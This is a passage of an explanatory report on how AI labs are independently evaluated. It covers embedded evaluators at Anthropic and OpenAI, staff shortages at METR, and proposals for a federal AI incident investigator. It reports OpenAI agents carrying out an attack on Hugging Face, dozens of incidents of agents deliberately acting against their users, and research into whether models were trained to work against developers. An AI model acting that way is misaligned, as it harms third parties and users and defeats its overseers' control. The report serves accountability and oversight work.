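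The first company Anthropic named was Accenture, the employer of the three men who had predicted the job of explainer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work and that Anthropic pays for it. The two companies also have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture's staff may do honest work, but a critical report could cost their employer far more than the evaluation fee.

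METR has six researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the step but argues that six people cannot audit a laboratory like Anthropic. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell points out that a large bank gets teams of resident examiners. He predicts that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

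OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will monitor training runs and look for the sources of unwanted behaviour. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. METR had to leave this question out of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

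The terms are more restrictive than the promise of employee-level access suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions listed in the article come largely from announcements by the parties to the assessments.

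Apollo has some protection. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers will at least see where some of the gaps are. That was often impossible with the Apple Card inquiry.

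### Too few investigators

METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026. It offered up to $503,000 a year for some posts but could not fill them, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise enough money but could not find enough people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes this shortage as METR's most immediate concern.

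The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Hugging Face inquiry took three people about four weeks, or 60 working days in all. At that rate, investigating all 44 incidents would take roughly 2,640 working days, enough to occupy 12 people, about a third of METR's staff, for a year. METR wants full investigations only for the worst cases. But each would take longer than the Hugging Face inquiry, because METR also wants investigators to run the models and analyse the training data, and it could do neither in those four weeks.

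In ordinary companies the shortage is less clear. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the IAPP found that 98.5% of organisations need more AI governance staff, but few managers would say in a survey that they have enough people. When the IAPP asked in 2024 what made AI governance difficult, 31% chose a shortage of qualified AI professionals (its summary gives 23.5%), while 49% chose a lack of understanding of AI itself. Some of those companies might do better to train their existing staff, as Sun Life does.

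### A public investigator for AI

Congress could also create a body to do this work. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal investigator for serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their plan, which is modelled on the NTSB. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a defined trigger, limit the investigation to that incident and keep some information confidential.

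They mainly argue that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. OpenAI had limited the outside inquiry to one week, and according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), researchers later found nearly 20,000 more posts. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* mentions claims that the agents had used at least ten websites OpenAI had not disclosed. An investigator free to set its own scope might have looked for the posts and websites from the start.

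Public bodies are already investigating, but with modest results so far. The Next Web lists a Senate subcommittee, a group of House Democrats and 42 state attorneys general, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. House members asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August and received some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general have stronger powers, but they look for violations of the law, so companies have good reason to admit as little as possible. The NTSB gets more cooperation partly because nobody can use its reports in a lawsuit for damages.

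Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, prefers to hold AI companies to the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers, so that they pay for the harm their systems cause (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Liability would give developers a reason to prevent incidents and would need no new agency. But a court could order OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face without finding out why the agents attacked, and other developers need to know that to avoid the same mistake. Congress could adopt both liability and an investigator if it kept the investigator's findings out of the lawsuits.

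The body would need evidence as well as powers. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and brakes on highways while the driver watches the road. It complained that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). An AI investigator would face the same problem if nobody had saved a system's chains of thought. It would also need to learn that incidents had happened. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill described by PYMNTS, would require reports of high-risk incidents to the federal government. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed its own federal reporting system, arguing that existing public databases are too limited in scope and reliability for government use.

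The strongest practical objection to a public investigative body is the shortage of staff. It would have to recruit from the same small group as METR and the laboratories, probably for less money. It could hire METR's staff by contract, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but this would give the same few experts more authority without increasing their number. Congress would therefore do better to start with a small body that investigates a few serious cases a year. Even a few investigators with the power to demand training records could establish causes that a much larger team working by invitation could not.

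It is doubtful that Congress will act. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill for independent security audits by accredited auditors, and Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new federal agency. But Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September were split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* gave any AI safety law only a remote chance of passing before the November election.

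### Whether AI systems will do the explaining

If people are scarce, AI could fill the gap, and to some extent it already does. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the same hearing that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems because agents often work too fast and in too great a number for people to supervise them in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, expects this to go much further. He compares the people at a future AI company to a board of directors that has only AI employees and relies on the explanations they write (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

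METR needed AI analysts to get through the Hugging Face transcripts, but its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called their analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Better models may be harder to mislead, but people may also find it harder to spot mistakes in the models' explanations.

Even a reliable AI analyst could not take responsibility for a decision. Daugherty made this point to the MIT class in 2018, when Uber was under investigation for keeping surge pricing during a state of emergency. He said an algorithm might recommend the higher price, but a machine is not accountable for a company's business decisions. A company can dismiss executives, and a court can fine them or question them under oath, but these measures have no obvious equivalent for a model.

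But a person who answers for a system without understanding it may only be someone to blame. The overseer of a credit model is responsible in a useful sense only if they could have learned that the model fails for new customers and stopped the bank from using it for them. An AI analyst can help the overseer learn this by finding the pattern, if a validator then checks it against the actual defaults. The bank has to give the overseer the authority to stop that use even if a sales manager objects.

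The same applies to company executives. Daugherty used to warn them that they would be the ones "in front of Congress" if they neglected these matters. Hawley's subcommittee invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to explain the Hugging Face attack at its September hearing, but Altman declined, according to Hawley.
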